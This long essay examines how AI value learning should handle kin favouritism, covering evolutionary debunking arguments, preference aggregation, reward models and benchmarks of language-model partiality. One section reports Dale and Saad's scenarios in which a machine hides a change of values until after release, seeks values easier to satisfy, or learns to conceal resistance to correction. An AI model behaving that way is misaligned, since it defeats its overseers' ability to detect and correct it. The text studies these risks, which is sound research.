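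Street gives up realism and holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they value. On this view, Ruth's reason to save her daughter can be perfectly good even though evolution explains why she has it. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* similarly defines human values by the preferences people evolved to have. The general argument therefore gives a designer who rejects realism no reason to correct kin bias. Justifying a correction requires an argument that discredits partiality but not impartiality.

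### Does impartial benevolence escape?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that natural selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence. They draw on Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Selection would not have favoured this belief, they argue, because it would have led our ancestors to spend food and effort on strangers' children. They think people came to believe it by reasoning. Our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, but once they had it, they could also discover truths that did not help them survive.

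Roger Crisp objects that universal benevolence might simply extend a concern for others that did evolve. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that selection would have produced concern for kin, for partners in cooperation and for members of small groups, typically of no more than 200 people, but not for outsiders who could offer nothing in return. This is plausible, but impartial benevolence could still have an evolutionary origin too, though a less direct one. Selection could have supplied sympathy and a habit of generalising, which people then combined to reach the principle, even if selection did not favour the principle itself.

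Hooker gives an example of a partial judgement that evolution does not seem to explain: one should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that universal benevolence already supports this, because the benefit is larger. If Hooker added that the old relative should also come before a stranger who would benefit even more, they would suspect another source of bias, since people learn morality mostly from parents and elders, who gain when the young favour their families. However, many people also learned from their parents or in church that everyone matters equally, so the same suspicion threatens that belief too.

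Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their argument persuasive but not decisive. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, is more sceptical about the evolutionary history. He warns against evolutionary just-so stories and also against "comforting just *not* so stories", which confidently assert that evolution cannot explain a belief. His main objection, though, grants their whole account of where the two beliefs came from.

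### Kahane's dilemma about suffering

Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. A rescue drone programmed only with this principle would have no basis for pulling anyone out of the water unless it was also programmed to treat drowning as bad for people. Utilitarians add that suffering is bad and happiness is good.

Kahane points out that evolution explains the belief that suffering is bad at least as easily as it explains kin favouritism. Street asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would leave few descendants, so selection would have made our ancestors treat pain as something to avoid, whether or not pain is bad in the realist's sense. Anyone who rejects the belief about kin because of its evolutionary origin must therefore reject the belief about suffering too.

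If a machine corrected its values by discarding every belief with an evolutionary explanation, the beliefs about well-being it kept would be strange. It might keep the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation, or of celibate communion with God, since evolution does not obviously explain either. It might then promote monastic life impartially and let the ferry passengers drown.

Kahane considers several ways to save the belief about suffering, and argues that each also saves partiality:

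- One could deny that evolution explains the belief. But a tendency to help one's children would have been useless to our ancestors without some idea of what was good for children, so selection must have shaped the two together.
- One could say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad. Many people would say the same about a parent's special duties.
- One could start from the conviction that suffering is bad. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if a normative claim of this kind is true, a realist can explain how evolution led us to believe it without tracking moral truths. A partialist can likewise start from the conviction that parents owe more to their own children, and add that evolution luckily led people to believe it.
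- One could abandon realism, so that pain is bad because we hate it. But people also care more about their own children, and a morality built from their attitudes is unlikely to be strictly impartial.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer returned to the problem in 2014, arguing that the belief that pain is bad would have given no evolutionary advantage, because pain already feels bad enough to make us avoid it. Jaquet (2018) replies in *Evolution and utilitarianism* that the belief could still be a by-product of an aversion that selection did produce. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument also seems to help the partialist. Ruth loves her daughter and would swim to her without any theory of parental duty, so the belief that she owes her daughter more would have given little further evolutionary advantage.

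Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, reverses the usual story by suggesting that the earliest creatures that could feel pain may have hated it because it really is bad, before injury was painful. Selection then favoured creatures that happened to feel pain when injured, since they already had a reason to avoid the feeling. If so, the belief that pain is bad is a response to the truth. But this account requires very simple animals to respond to an objective value, and the main evidence for it is that pain seems to merit our hatred. A mother could similarly say that her child's cry seems to merit a special response from her.

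Jaquet's better solution is to be a realist about morality but not about well-being. On this view, pain is bad for people because they dislike it, and everyone's well-being matters equally whatever anyone thinks. Evolution then doesn't undermine the belief that pain is bad, since it shaped the dislikes that make the belief true. A utilitarian can therefore reject partiality and still hold that suffering is bad. But the solution still relies on the claim that universal benevolence owes nothing to evolution. It also gives no reason to be a realist about duties in particular, and a partialist who thinks that duties depend on people's attitudes can accept both that suffering is bad and that Ruth has a special duty.

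Kahane's objection therefore succeeds against arguments that rely on evolution alone to establish impartiality. A designer can't reject people's judgements about kin merely because selection explains them and still trust their judgements about suffering, which selection also explains.

### What happens when a machine accepts such an argument

A capable machine may come across debunking arguments whatever its designers think of them. Dale and Saad treat these arguments as a test of alignment methods for two reasons. First, they are among the best empirical arguments for changing our values, so a method that can't handle them is incomplete. Second, if one of them can make an aligned system misaligned, other philosophical arguments probably can too. Even an unsound argument can be dangerous, since a system might accept it.

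Designers also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a different target for the machine. If it serves people's preferences, people may want it to take the origins of their values into account. If it aims at what is right, a debunking argument may remove some candidate values or change their weights. If it combines many people's preferences, the argument may affect whose preferences count. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure might exclude people whose preferences depend thoroughly on discredited beliefs about insiders and outsiders, but applying such a rule to kin bias could exclude most parents.

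Keeping the arguments away from the machine is unlikely to work. The premises are scattered through its training data, and removing them all would damage its other reasoning. A powerful system could also find the arguments online after its release, when a change in its values would be harder to correct. It might also detect that someone had hidden them and infer that they must be good.

Training a machine to accept every debunking argument would soon leave it with values nobody intended. Dale and Saad therefore consider training it to accept some and reject others, but they find four ways for this to fail:

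- The machine may hide a change of values until after its release, much as a child in a strict religious home might put off exploring her doubts until she leaves.
- It may learn too broad a lesson. Suppose engineers teach it to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice comes from tribal instincts. It may go on to reject other beliefs with the same source, perhaps including "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family".
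- It may look for arguments that would give it values it finds easier to satisfy.
- It may apply the argument to itself, since its values came from people who are themselves products of evolution and who often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth.

In the second case, the machine could pass every test its engineers thought to set and still tell Ruth that her daughter has no special claim on her. Dale and Saad assume that some beliefs about friends and family are warranted, which impartialists would dispute. But even an impartialist should worry about a machine that dropped those beliefs by accident, because nothing would stop it from also dropping the belief that suffering is bad.

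### Why Dale and Saad would rather it changed too little

Dale and Saad recommend designing machines to err toward changing their values too little. A wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any safe and powerful machine dangerous, but a correct response won't make a dangerous machine safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes as long as none of them destroys her future.

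A machine that had followed this policy in a slaveholding society would have been slow to abandon the views it learned there. Dale and Saad answer that people must be able to correct it later. They doubt that training on ordinary human feedback would teach a machine to respond well, since most raters have never studied these arguments. They would rather use the feedback to train it to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. This could fail too, because a machine often has reason to protect its existing values, and punishing visible resistance may only teach it to hide its resistance.

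Their favoured design is a parliament of AI systems that differ in training or outlook. Members can only vote, and the parliament acts only when enough of them agree. If a bad debunking argument persuades one member, it should fail to persuade others, so the parliament would usually do nothing.

Dale and Saad sketch a test of a "parliament" made up of three copies of the language model GPT-4, which engineers would train to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give the copies fabricated evidence that people believe premature death is bad only because of evolution. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if even one copy voted no. Dale and Saad do not report having run the test.

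The protection depends on how different the members are. If each had an independent 10% chance of voting to kill, all three would do so once in a thousand votes, but if they shared the same flaw, they could do so once in ten. Three copies of one model could easily share flaws, though Dale and Saad also suggest using members with different architectures and training data.

Inaction can also be unsafe, as they admit for combat and highway driving. The same is true of a rescue at sea, where all three people may drown if the members can't agree on whether to send the lifeboat to Ruth's daughter or the two strangers.

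### If the argument succeeds, fails or stays uncertain

If the argument against kin favouritism succeeds, a system that treats ratings as evidence of what is right should stop counting approval of favouring kin as evidence. That alone wouldn't justify weighting kin and strangers equally, because an unjustified belief may still be true and partiality may have other grounds, such as a promise or a shared life. The argument most weakens partiality based only on a blood tie. John hasn't spoken to his cousin in years, so little else supports her claim on his help. Ruth's partiality towards the daughter she raised can also rest on their history, which would be the same if the girl were adopted. A designer could therefore discount any extra weight that raters give to biological relatedness alone, but keep the weight they give to years of care.

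A system that aims only to represent what people value can record Ruth's love for her daughter whether or not the evolutionary argument discredits kin favouritism, since the argument is no evidence that she values the girl any less. A system that extrapolates people's values would have to take the argument into account if learning about evolution changed what they wanted.

If the evolutionary argument fails, human approval of kin favouritism keeps whatever evidential weight it had before. Correcting for kin bias would then need another justification, such as Singer's drowning child argument, which does not depend on evolution.

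A machine will most likely be uncertain whether kin favouritism is justified, and this is the hardest case to design for. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the view that Ruth's daughter should count three times as much as a stranger, and 40% to the view that she should count the same. Her expected weight is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which is more than the two strangers' combined weight of 2. If a debunking argument lowers the first probability to 40%, her expected weight falls to 1.8, and the machine favours the strangers instead. Dale and Saad note that averaging across moral theories in this way requires comparing their values on one scale, which is controversial.

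A machine should not make that change on its own after reading about Hamilton's rule. An advisory system can tell its overseers that an argument has changed its estimate, then wait for them to decide whether to retrain it. A lifeboat system has no time to ask during a rescue, so its operators should decide beforehand how much weight it gives each person.

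## Does adding up partial preferences produce an impartial result?

The operators could try to avoid choosing those weights by adding up what everyone wants. In general, this treats everyone equally only if everyone has equally devoted relatives among the people whose wishes the machine adds up. Ruth wants the boat to go to her daughter, but the two strangers may have mothers who want it to go to them. If the machine counts those mothers' wishes too, and they are as devoted as Ruth, the favouritism could cancel out, even though everyone the machine learned from was partial.

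### When favouritism cancels

Suppose each person gives a weight of 1 to their own good, 0.5 to a sibling's and 0.1 to a stranger's, and the machine adds up the weights each person receives. With two pairs of siblings, everyone receives 1 from themselves, 0.5 from their sibling and 0.1 from each of two strangers, for a total of 1.7. The result is therefore impartial even though all four people are partial.

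Now suppose the voters are two siblings, A and B, and an unrelated man, C. A fourth person, D, is a stranger to all of them and has no vote.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight from B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight from C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

C's good counts three quarters as much as A's, though nobody has anything against him. If the machine can give A a benefit worth 1 or C a benefit worth 1.3, the weighted values are 1.6 and 1.56, so it chooses A even though C would benefit more. Favouritism cancels out only when every column has the same total.

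The same thing can happen on the ferry. Suppose everyone aboard votes, and gives any relative the weight of a sibling. If each of the three people in the water has exactly one relative aboard, a mother, each receives a total weight of 1.9, so the two strangers together count twice as much as Ruth's daughter. But if the daughter has five relatives aboard and the strangers have none, her total is 3.7 and the strangers' combined total is 3.4, so the boat goes to her because she travelled with a large family.

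Having relatives matters less in a large population, provided that people care somewhat about strangers. In a town of 1,000 voters with the same weights, someone with ten relatives receives a total weight of 104.9 and someone with none receives 100.9, a difference of about 4%. An outsider without a vote receives 100. The voters' small concern for each stranger adds up, as it did when partial donors voted for public giving. If people instead give strangers a weight of 0.001, the totals are about 7 for the person with ten relatives, 2 for the person with none and 1 for the outsider.

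The outsider therefore depends entirely on the voters' generosity. Korinek and Balwit (2022) likewise argue in *Aligned with Whom?* that any system that serves whoever sets its goals considers its effects on other people only as far as that person is altruistic. Animals and future people are outsiders like D under any scheme that gives votes only to living humans, including the extrapolation proposal.

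### Giving every voter the same total

A and B might seem to have too much influence because, leaving D aside, each assigns weights that sum to 1.6, while C's weights sum to 1.2. The machine could correct this by scaling each voter's weights to sum to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from A | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.063 |
| Weight from B | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.063 |
| Weight from C | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
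| Total | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

The gap is much smaller, but it remains because scaling equalises how much people give, not how much they receive. C gives the two siblings a total of about 0.17 of his vote and gets back about 0.13. If nobody cared about strangers, each person's total would be 1. With D included, A and B receive 0.96 each, C receives 0.89, and D receives 0.19.

Scaling also discards information about how strongly people care. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi thinks society should give priority to intensely felt desires, and that people show this intensity by the risks they will take. His example is someone who risks his life to escape a government that has shut him out of higher education. By that measure, a mother who would swim through a storm for her daughter has an exceptionally strong desire to save her. Because that desire is so strong, scaling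 gives less weight to everything else she wants, including her own good.

### Caring about someone's whole satisfaction

So far, A cares about B's own good, such as health and income. But A may also want B to be satisfied with life as a whole, and B's satisfaction may depend partly on how well A is doing. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call such preferences interdependent and give a parent's concern for a child as an example. Researchers can model these preferences with recursive utility functions, in which one person's utility depends partly on another's.

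Let u be a person's own good and V their whole satisfaction. If each sibling adds half of the other's satisfaction to her own, and strangers count for nothing, then:

V(A) = u(A) + 0.5 × V(B)

V(B) = u(B) + 0.5 × V(A)

V(C) = u(C)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 4/3 × u(A) + 2/3 × u(B), and V(B) is the mirror image. The total is therefore:

V(A) + V(B) + V(C) = 2u(A) + 2u(B) + u(C)

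Each sibling counts twice as much as C. If A gains 1, B's satisfaction rises by 0.5, which raises A's by another 0.25, which raises B's by another 0.125, and so on, for a total of 2. If each sibling cared only about the other's own good, the total would be 1.5.

Closer families produce much larger effects. If two siblings each add 0.9 of the other's satisfaction to their own, they count 10 each. If three siblings each add half of both the others' satisfaction, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Scaling each person's weights to sum to 1 would make A, B and C count equally again, but only because nobody in the example cares about strangers.

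Harsanyi's symmetry axiom does not prevent this result. It requires the social score to treat everyone's utility alike, and the sum above does so, because V(A), V(B) and V(C) each enter it once. The inequality comes from the utilities themselves, which already count some people's good more than others'. Weighting utilities equally gives people equal weight only if each person's utility measures just their own good.

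Whether the siblings' extra weight is a mistake depends partly on whether B's own life improves. If A's recovery from an illness makes B happier, two people's lives have improved and the machine should count both. But suppose B has moved abroad and will never hear of the recovery she would have wanted. Her wish has come true, but her life is no different. The economist Ng, replying to Harsanyi, argues that when concern for others makes someone's preferences diverge from her own welfare, social evaluation should ignore that concern. On his view, the machine would count Ruth's grief if her daughter drowned, but would give no further weight to her wish that the girl live.

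### Leaving out preferences about other people

Ronald Dworkin had proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He thought that equal consideration requires respecting only personal preferences, because including external ones leads to double counting. In the first table, A's good counts once because A wants it and again, at half strength, because B wants it too.

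Dworkin's rule counts only the weight each voter gives themselves. A, B and C then receive 1 each, which is impartial, but D receives nothing, because all of D's 0.3 came from other people's concern. The rule would also ignore what parents want for babies too young to vote. A designer who adopted it would have to give everyone who matters a vote, or appoint someone to vote on their behalf.

The distinction is also hard to apply to families. Ruth wants her daughter to live, which is about what someone else gets, but she also wants to be the one who rescues her, which is about what Ruth does. If the second wish is personal, much of her partiality passes through the filter. B could also dispute the charge of double counting by answering that she had one vote, like everybody else, and chose to use part of it for her sister. This is a good answer if everyone's weights sum to 1, but not if B's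 family gets extra influence just because its members are fond of each other.

Harsanyi would exclude much less. He thinks our moral commitments to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill toward one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. He therefore leaves out "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they survive full information and careful reasoning. This exclusion protects people whom others hate, but it doesn't help people whom nobody especially loves. If A resented C enough to give him a weight of −0.5, C's total would fall to 0.6, and the exclusion would raise it to 1.1. But nobody is hostile in the original table, so C still gets 1.2 and the siblings still get 1.6. A racist could also keep much of his influence by saying, perhaps sincerely, that he doesn't hate other races and merely loves his own.

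Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, would exclude racist preferences as well as malicious ones. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, so that a utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fanciful because no real bigot's desire is intense enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that even mild desires can outweigh it if there are enough bigots. If 1,000 people would each gain 1 from removing ten people who would each lose 50, the gains total 1,000 and the losses 500. Large numbers can make mild favouritism decisive in the same way, as with Ruth's daughter's relatives on the ferry.

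Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, hopes that people will exclude many of their selfish preferences themselves, a process he calls laundering preferences. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people gain little by voting selfishly and may as well vote on principle. He cites evidence that American voters respond more to the national economy than to their own finances, though the researchers who found this explained it differently. People also vote for projects that will bring benefits only after they die. Ruth might beg a receptionist to move her daughter up the clinic's queue but vote for a rule that ranks children by need.

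Goodin would have officials disregard some of the objectionable preferences that survive this process. He suggests, for instance, extending legislatures' rules against insulting other members to cover insults to groups of citizens. Legislators could still vote for racist measures but could not defend them in the chamber on racist grounds. He admits that this might be little more than a "polite fiction", but thinks it would protect people's self-respect. The equivalent for a machine would be a rule against citing family loyalty as a reason. That would be a weak safeguard, since the model could still favour relatives and give other reasons.

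The table gives the totals under each proposal and what each one discards.

| Proposal | A and B | C | D | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weights as they are | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Nothing |
| Scale each vote to 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.19 | How strongly people care |
| Dworkin | 1 | 1 | 0 | All concern for other people |
| Harsanyi | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Hostility |
| Goodin | Varies | Varies | Varies | Preferences people drop when voting, and some that officials reject |

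Excluding all concern for others can produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose Ruth could give up a holiday worth 3 to her and pay for music lessons worth 2 to her daughter. Ruth gives her daughter's gains a weight of 2, so the lessons are worth 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 to Ruth overall. Her daughter gives Ruth's gains and losses a weight of 0.5, so the lessons are worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to her overall. Both want the lessons, but a machine that counts only each person's own gains and losses gets 2 − 3 = −1 and recommends the holiday.

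This breaks the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Chang solves this by giving the Pareto principle priority, so that fairness applies only when people's preferences conflict and someone chooses to invoke it. Ruth could then buy the lessons, but the clinic could still ignore her wish to move her daughter up the queue, because the other children's parents would object.

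### Pooling norms instead

The siblings count for more than C because the machine adds up preferences about particular people. If A, B and C instead vote for a partial norm, such as one allowing people to put their own siblings first, the norm gets three votes and applies to C as well. Adding more relatives to the voters would add votes for the norm without giving any particular person extra weight.

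People will disagree about how far the permission should go. Suppose one voter would let parents count their own child twice as much as a stranger's, another would allow three times as much, and a third agrees with Asma, who would let everyone else die to save his son. The third answer sets no limit on the child's weight, so the three answers have no finite average, but their median is 3. Using the median keeps one extreme voter from setting the rule for everyone, though it also ignores how strongly he feels.

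A rule can give everyone the same permission and still leave some people with much less help. Suppose siblings A and B and a third person, C, each have an hour to spend helping the others. Each helps whoever they are closest to, so A and B help each other, and C, who has no favourite, divides his hour between them. A and B each receive an hour and a half, and C receives nothing. The gap is larger than in any of the weight tables because A and B give their whole hour to the person they favour instead of dividing it in proportion to their concern. People who endorse the permission to favour those closest to them may also endorse a minimum that everyone owes strangers, so a designer should ask about both.

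The permission to favour one's own siblings also doesn't determine where a machine should steer a lifeboat, because the machine has no siblings. The relevant norm is about how coastguards should act, and the American participants who preferred an impartial professor apparently also hold norms about how people in particular roles should act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that a system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people affected would have to agree on those standards. They point out that raters often already judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, instead of reporting what they want for themselves.

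However, a majority can hold an unfair norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that counting all raters' judgements equally will produce a harmful system if most raters are insensitive to some kind of discrimination. They suggest giving the people most directly affected more say, or in some cases a veto. For norms about family, those people would include C and others who have no relatives to favour them.

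### When "my child" means a different child for each rater

A reward model also combines people's judgements, though its designers may not think of it as a voting system. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to settle who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it.

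Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what the usual training method does when raters differ. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. The paper does not discuss families, but a rater's own child is a clear case of hidden context, and its effect depends on how the prompt refers to the child.

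Suppose a prompt asks whether to save Ruth's daughter or Ines's son, and every rater is related to one of the children and chooses that child. The preferences cancel only if the two families supply equal numbers of raters, in which case a Bradley-Terry model gives both answers the same score. If 60% of the raters belong to Ruth's family, the model scores saving her daughter higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

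Now suppose the prompt says "my child or two strangers", and each rater pictures their own child. Ruth and Ines both choose "save your child". They want different children to live, but the model receives the same answer from both, so their preferences count as agreement instead of cancelling. The model learns what looks just like a partial norm, even if no rater thinks that other parents should do the same. A designer who wanted favouritism to cancel could therefore reinforce it by replacing the two children's names with "my child".

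### What the reward model computes

Even with named people, a reward model does not calculate the totals in the weight tables. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if it has unlimited data and can give each answer any score. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to each of the alternatives.

Suppose two siblings, A and B, and a third person, C, rate answers that would each help one of the three. A and B both prefer helping either sibling to helping C, while C puts himself first and is indifferent between the siblings. Helping A ties with helping B and beats helping C in two thirds of comparisons, so its Borda count is about 0.58. Helping C has a count of 0.33. Scaling everyone's weights would not change these counts, because they depend only on the order of each rater's preferences. A model trained hard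 toward the highest score might never help C.

Losing information about how strongly people prefer something can hurt people like C in everyday advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to see information about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. A parenting assistant could make a similar mistake. Suppose 80% of its raters have relatives nearby and prefer the advice "ask your family to babysit" to advice on finding emergency childcare, but only by 1 point each. The other 20% have no family to ask and prefer the childcare advice by 10 points each. The childcare advice has the higher average value, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the babysitting advice gets the higher score, by ln(80/20), about 1.39.

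Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because doing so can sometimes benefit them under a Borda count. This complicates Goodin's hope that people with little individual influence will answer on principle, especially if a large family or company can coordinate its raters.

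Borda counting sometimes helps impartiality. Suppose 45% of raters are Ruth's family and want to save her daughter, 45% are Ines's family and want to save her son, and 10% want to draw lots. Each family prefers drawing lots to saving the other family's child, and the remaining raters are indifferent between the children. Drawing lots has a Borda count of 0.55 and saving either child has 0.475, so drawing lots, the fairest answer, wins even though only 10% of raters put it first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the rule tends to favour widely acceptable answers over divisive ones.

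But they also describe how near-duplicate answers can distort the result. Suppose 55% of raters prefer saving Ines's son to saving Ruth's daughter. If those are the only two answers, the son wins. Now add a clumsier wording of "save Ruth's daughter" that everyone thinks is slightly worse than the original. The original wording beats the clumsier one every time and beats "save Ines's son" 45% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.725, while the son's is still 0.55. The daughter now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about either child. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen in practice. One remedy is to give an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, but somebody then has to decide which answers count as similar.

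A real reward model must also use the same parameters to score every answer, including answers no one has rated. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, because fitting the rest of the data can reverse the order of the two scores. The trained model can therefore fail to reflect a norm that everyone accepts.

### Keeping the disagreement

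Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on a data set in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version of their method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 77% on the harmlessness ratings alone, and only 53% on both together. The drop correctly indicated that a factor hidden from the model was affecting the ratings.

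They then used the low end of each range to choose between safe answers and harmful ones that a model had given to trick prompts. Another version of the method ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model, and was nearly as accurate at judging helpfulness. In the lifeboat case, this cautious approach would avoid "save Ruth's daughter", which some raters score very high and others very low, and would probably select drawing lots.

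It would not detect a problem with "save my child", however, because the raters all agree. To find out what they mean, a designer has to ask each of them a second question. For example, Ruth could judge her own choice on the ferry and then the one Ines faces, in which Ruth's daughter is one of the other two children. If Ruth accepts each mother putting her own child first, she probably holds a norm, but if she objects when Ines does it, she was probably just asking for her own child to be saved. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result in which one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but two per rater can under certain conditions.

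Developers can also avoid combining everyone's preferences into a single score. Pluralistic alignment tries to represent several points of view in one system, for example by training a separate reward model for each group of raters. Other methods infer each user's own preferences from a few choices. A personal assistant could then learn that Ruth's daughter comes first for Ruth and Ines's son for Ines, without the two preferences cancelling out. Halpern and colleagues note that personalising a system may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

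An assistant would also need to know when Ruth wants it to favour her family. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that people attach conditions to what they want, such as wanting a model to do something only on request, and that simple comparisons lose those conditions. Ruth may want her assistant to put her daughter first when it plans a birthday but not when it manages the clinic's queue.

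Personalisation doesn't help when people must share one decision, as they would in a lifeboat. One alternative is a maximal lottery. It picks an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. Suppose Ruth, Ines and another parent, Tom, each want their own child saved. Ruth's second choice is Ines's son, Ines's is Tom's son, and Tom's is Ruth's daughter. Two of the three prefer Ruth's daughter to Ines's son, two prefer Ines's son to Tom's, and two prefer Tom's son to Ruth's daughter. No child beats both of the others, so the maximal lottery gives each a one in three chance, which is an impartial result even though each parent favours their own child.

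When A, B and C vote, though, the maximal lottery gives C no chance, because two of the three prefer each sibling to him. If the operators want C to have the same chance as the others, they will have to ask people how a lifeboat should choose among strangers rather than whom they want it to save.

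## How partial today's language models are

Companies have already trained language models on pooled human judgements, so researchers can measure how much partiality the models learned. They usually give a model a questionnaire or a short story and compare its answers with people's.

### Agreement with impartial principles

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 language models of the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The scale measures impartial beneficence separately from willingness to harm some people for the good of others, with scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Language models' answers depend on how a question labels and orders the options, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed. They collected 540 answers from each model and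 averaged them.

A sample of 282 people had averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence. Ten models scored significantly higher, up to 6.14 for Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model. Claude 3 Opus (3.13) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) scored significantly lower. GPT-4 (3.64) and Llama 3 70B (4.01) did not clearly differ from people, and the remaining model's answers were too inconsistent to score. People had averaged 3.31 on harming some people to help others, and nine models scored significantly lower. Most models' answers therefore supported a strong duty to help everyone but opposed harming anyone to fulfil it.

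Larger models tended to be closer to people on impartial beneficence, but the comparison is rough because companies have not published the size of many models. Small models might also agree more readily with any noble-sounding statement, and reversing the scale doesn't correct for that. But the results do not depend on the exact wording of the scale. Nine models gave broadly similar answers to 90 new statements, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts in utilitarianism reviewed.

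We can infer little from these scores about how a model would treat Ruth's daughter. People who score high on impartial beneficence tend to see stronger obligations to strangers, but often to relatives too, and the same could be true of models.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models' moral judgements were further from people's. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 minor misdeeds were, from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Each misdeed violated one kind of value, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The gap was largest for loyalty, where the models were more lenient. This does not contradict the benchmark, since views about charity and disloyalty can change in different ways as models grow. Kirgis's example of disloyalty is an employee who jokes with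 competitors about his company's bad year, and a model could excuse that and still think a man should help his brother.

### When a stranger becomes family

To test partiality toward relatives more directly, researchers can change who is in danger. In one story used by Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A second version replaces the hostages with "your family". Two others keep the strangers but either spell out the good that the killing would do or describe the hostages' screams. In every version the model must choose between following a moral rule and breaking it. The researchers measured:

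shift = P(break the rule, changed story) − P(break the rule, original story)

The researchers tested 22 models in November 2025, asking about each version of a story 60 times and varying the wording and the order of the options. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the newest, so the results may not hold for models released since. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the stories, showing each person only one version of a story.

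| Change to the story | People | Average of 22 models | Two large DeepSeek models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| Suffering described | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.037 |
| Stranger becomes family or friend | 0.122 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.047 |

The 22-model average weights each company's average by its number of models. It covers 108 stories, whereas the human figures cover 20, so the comparison is approximate.

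Making the person in danger a relative or friend raised people's willingness to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, and the average model's by 5.3. This was the largest of the three shifts for people and the smallest for models. The human ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for this shift runs from 5 to 19 points and covers all but the lower end of the interval for consequences. The people surveyed were also mostly young and European.

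Individual models differed widely from the average. The 11 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had an average family shift of only 0.031. The two large DeepSeek models, with 671 billion parameters each, had shifts close to people's. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' sizes, but their newer models tended to be less sensitive to all three changes than their older ones.

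Attachment to rules can't fully explain the models' small family shift, because spelling out the consequences moved the average model about twice as far as the family tie did. Models and people also shifted on different stories. People shifted a lot when the family tie made an onlooker responsible for someone's care, as when breaking a law would help a parent, but many models responded weakly or inconsistently. Across the 20 stories, the rank correlation between people's family shifts and a model's was highest for Qwen2 7B, at 0.47, and was 0.03 for GPT-5.1.

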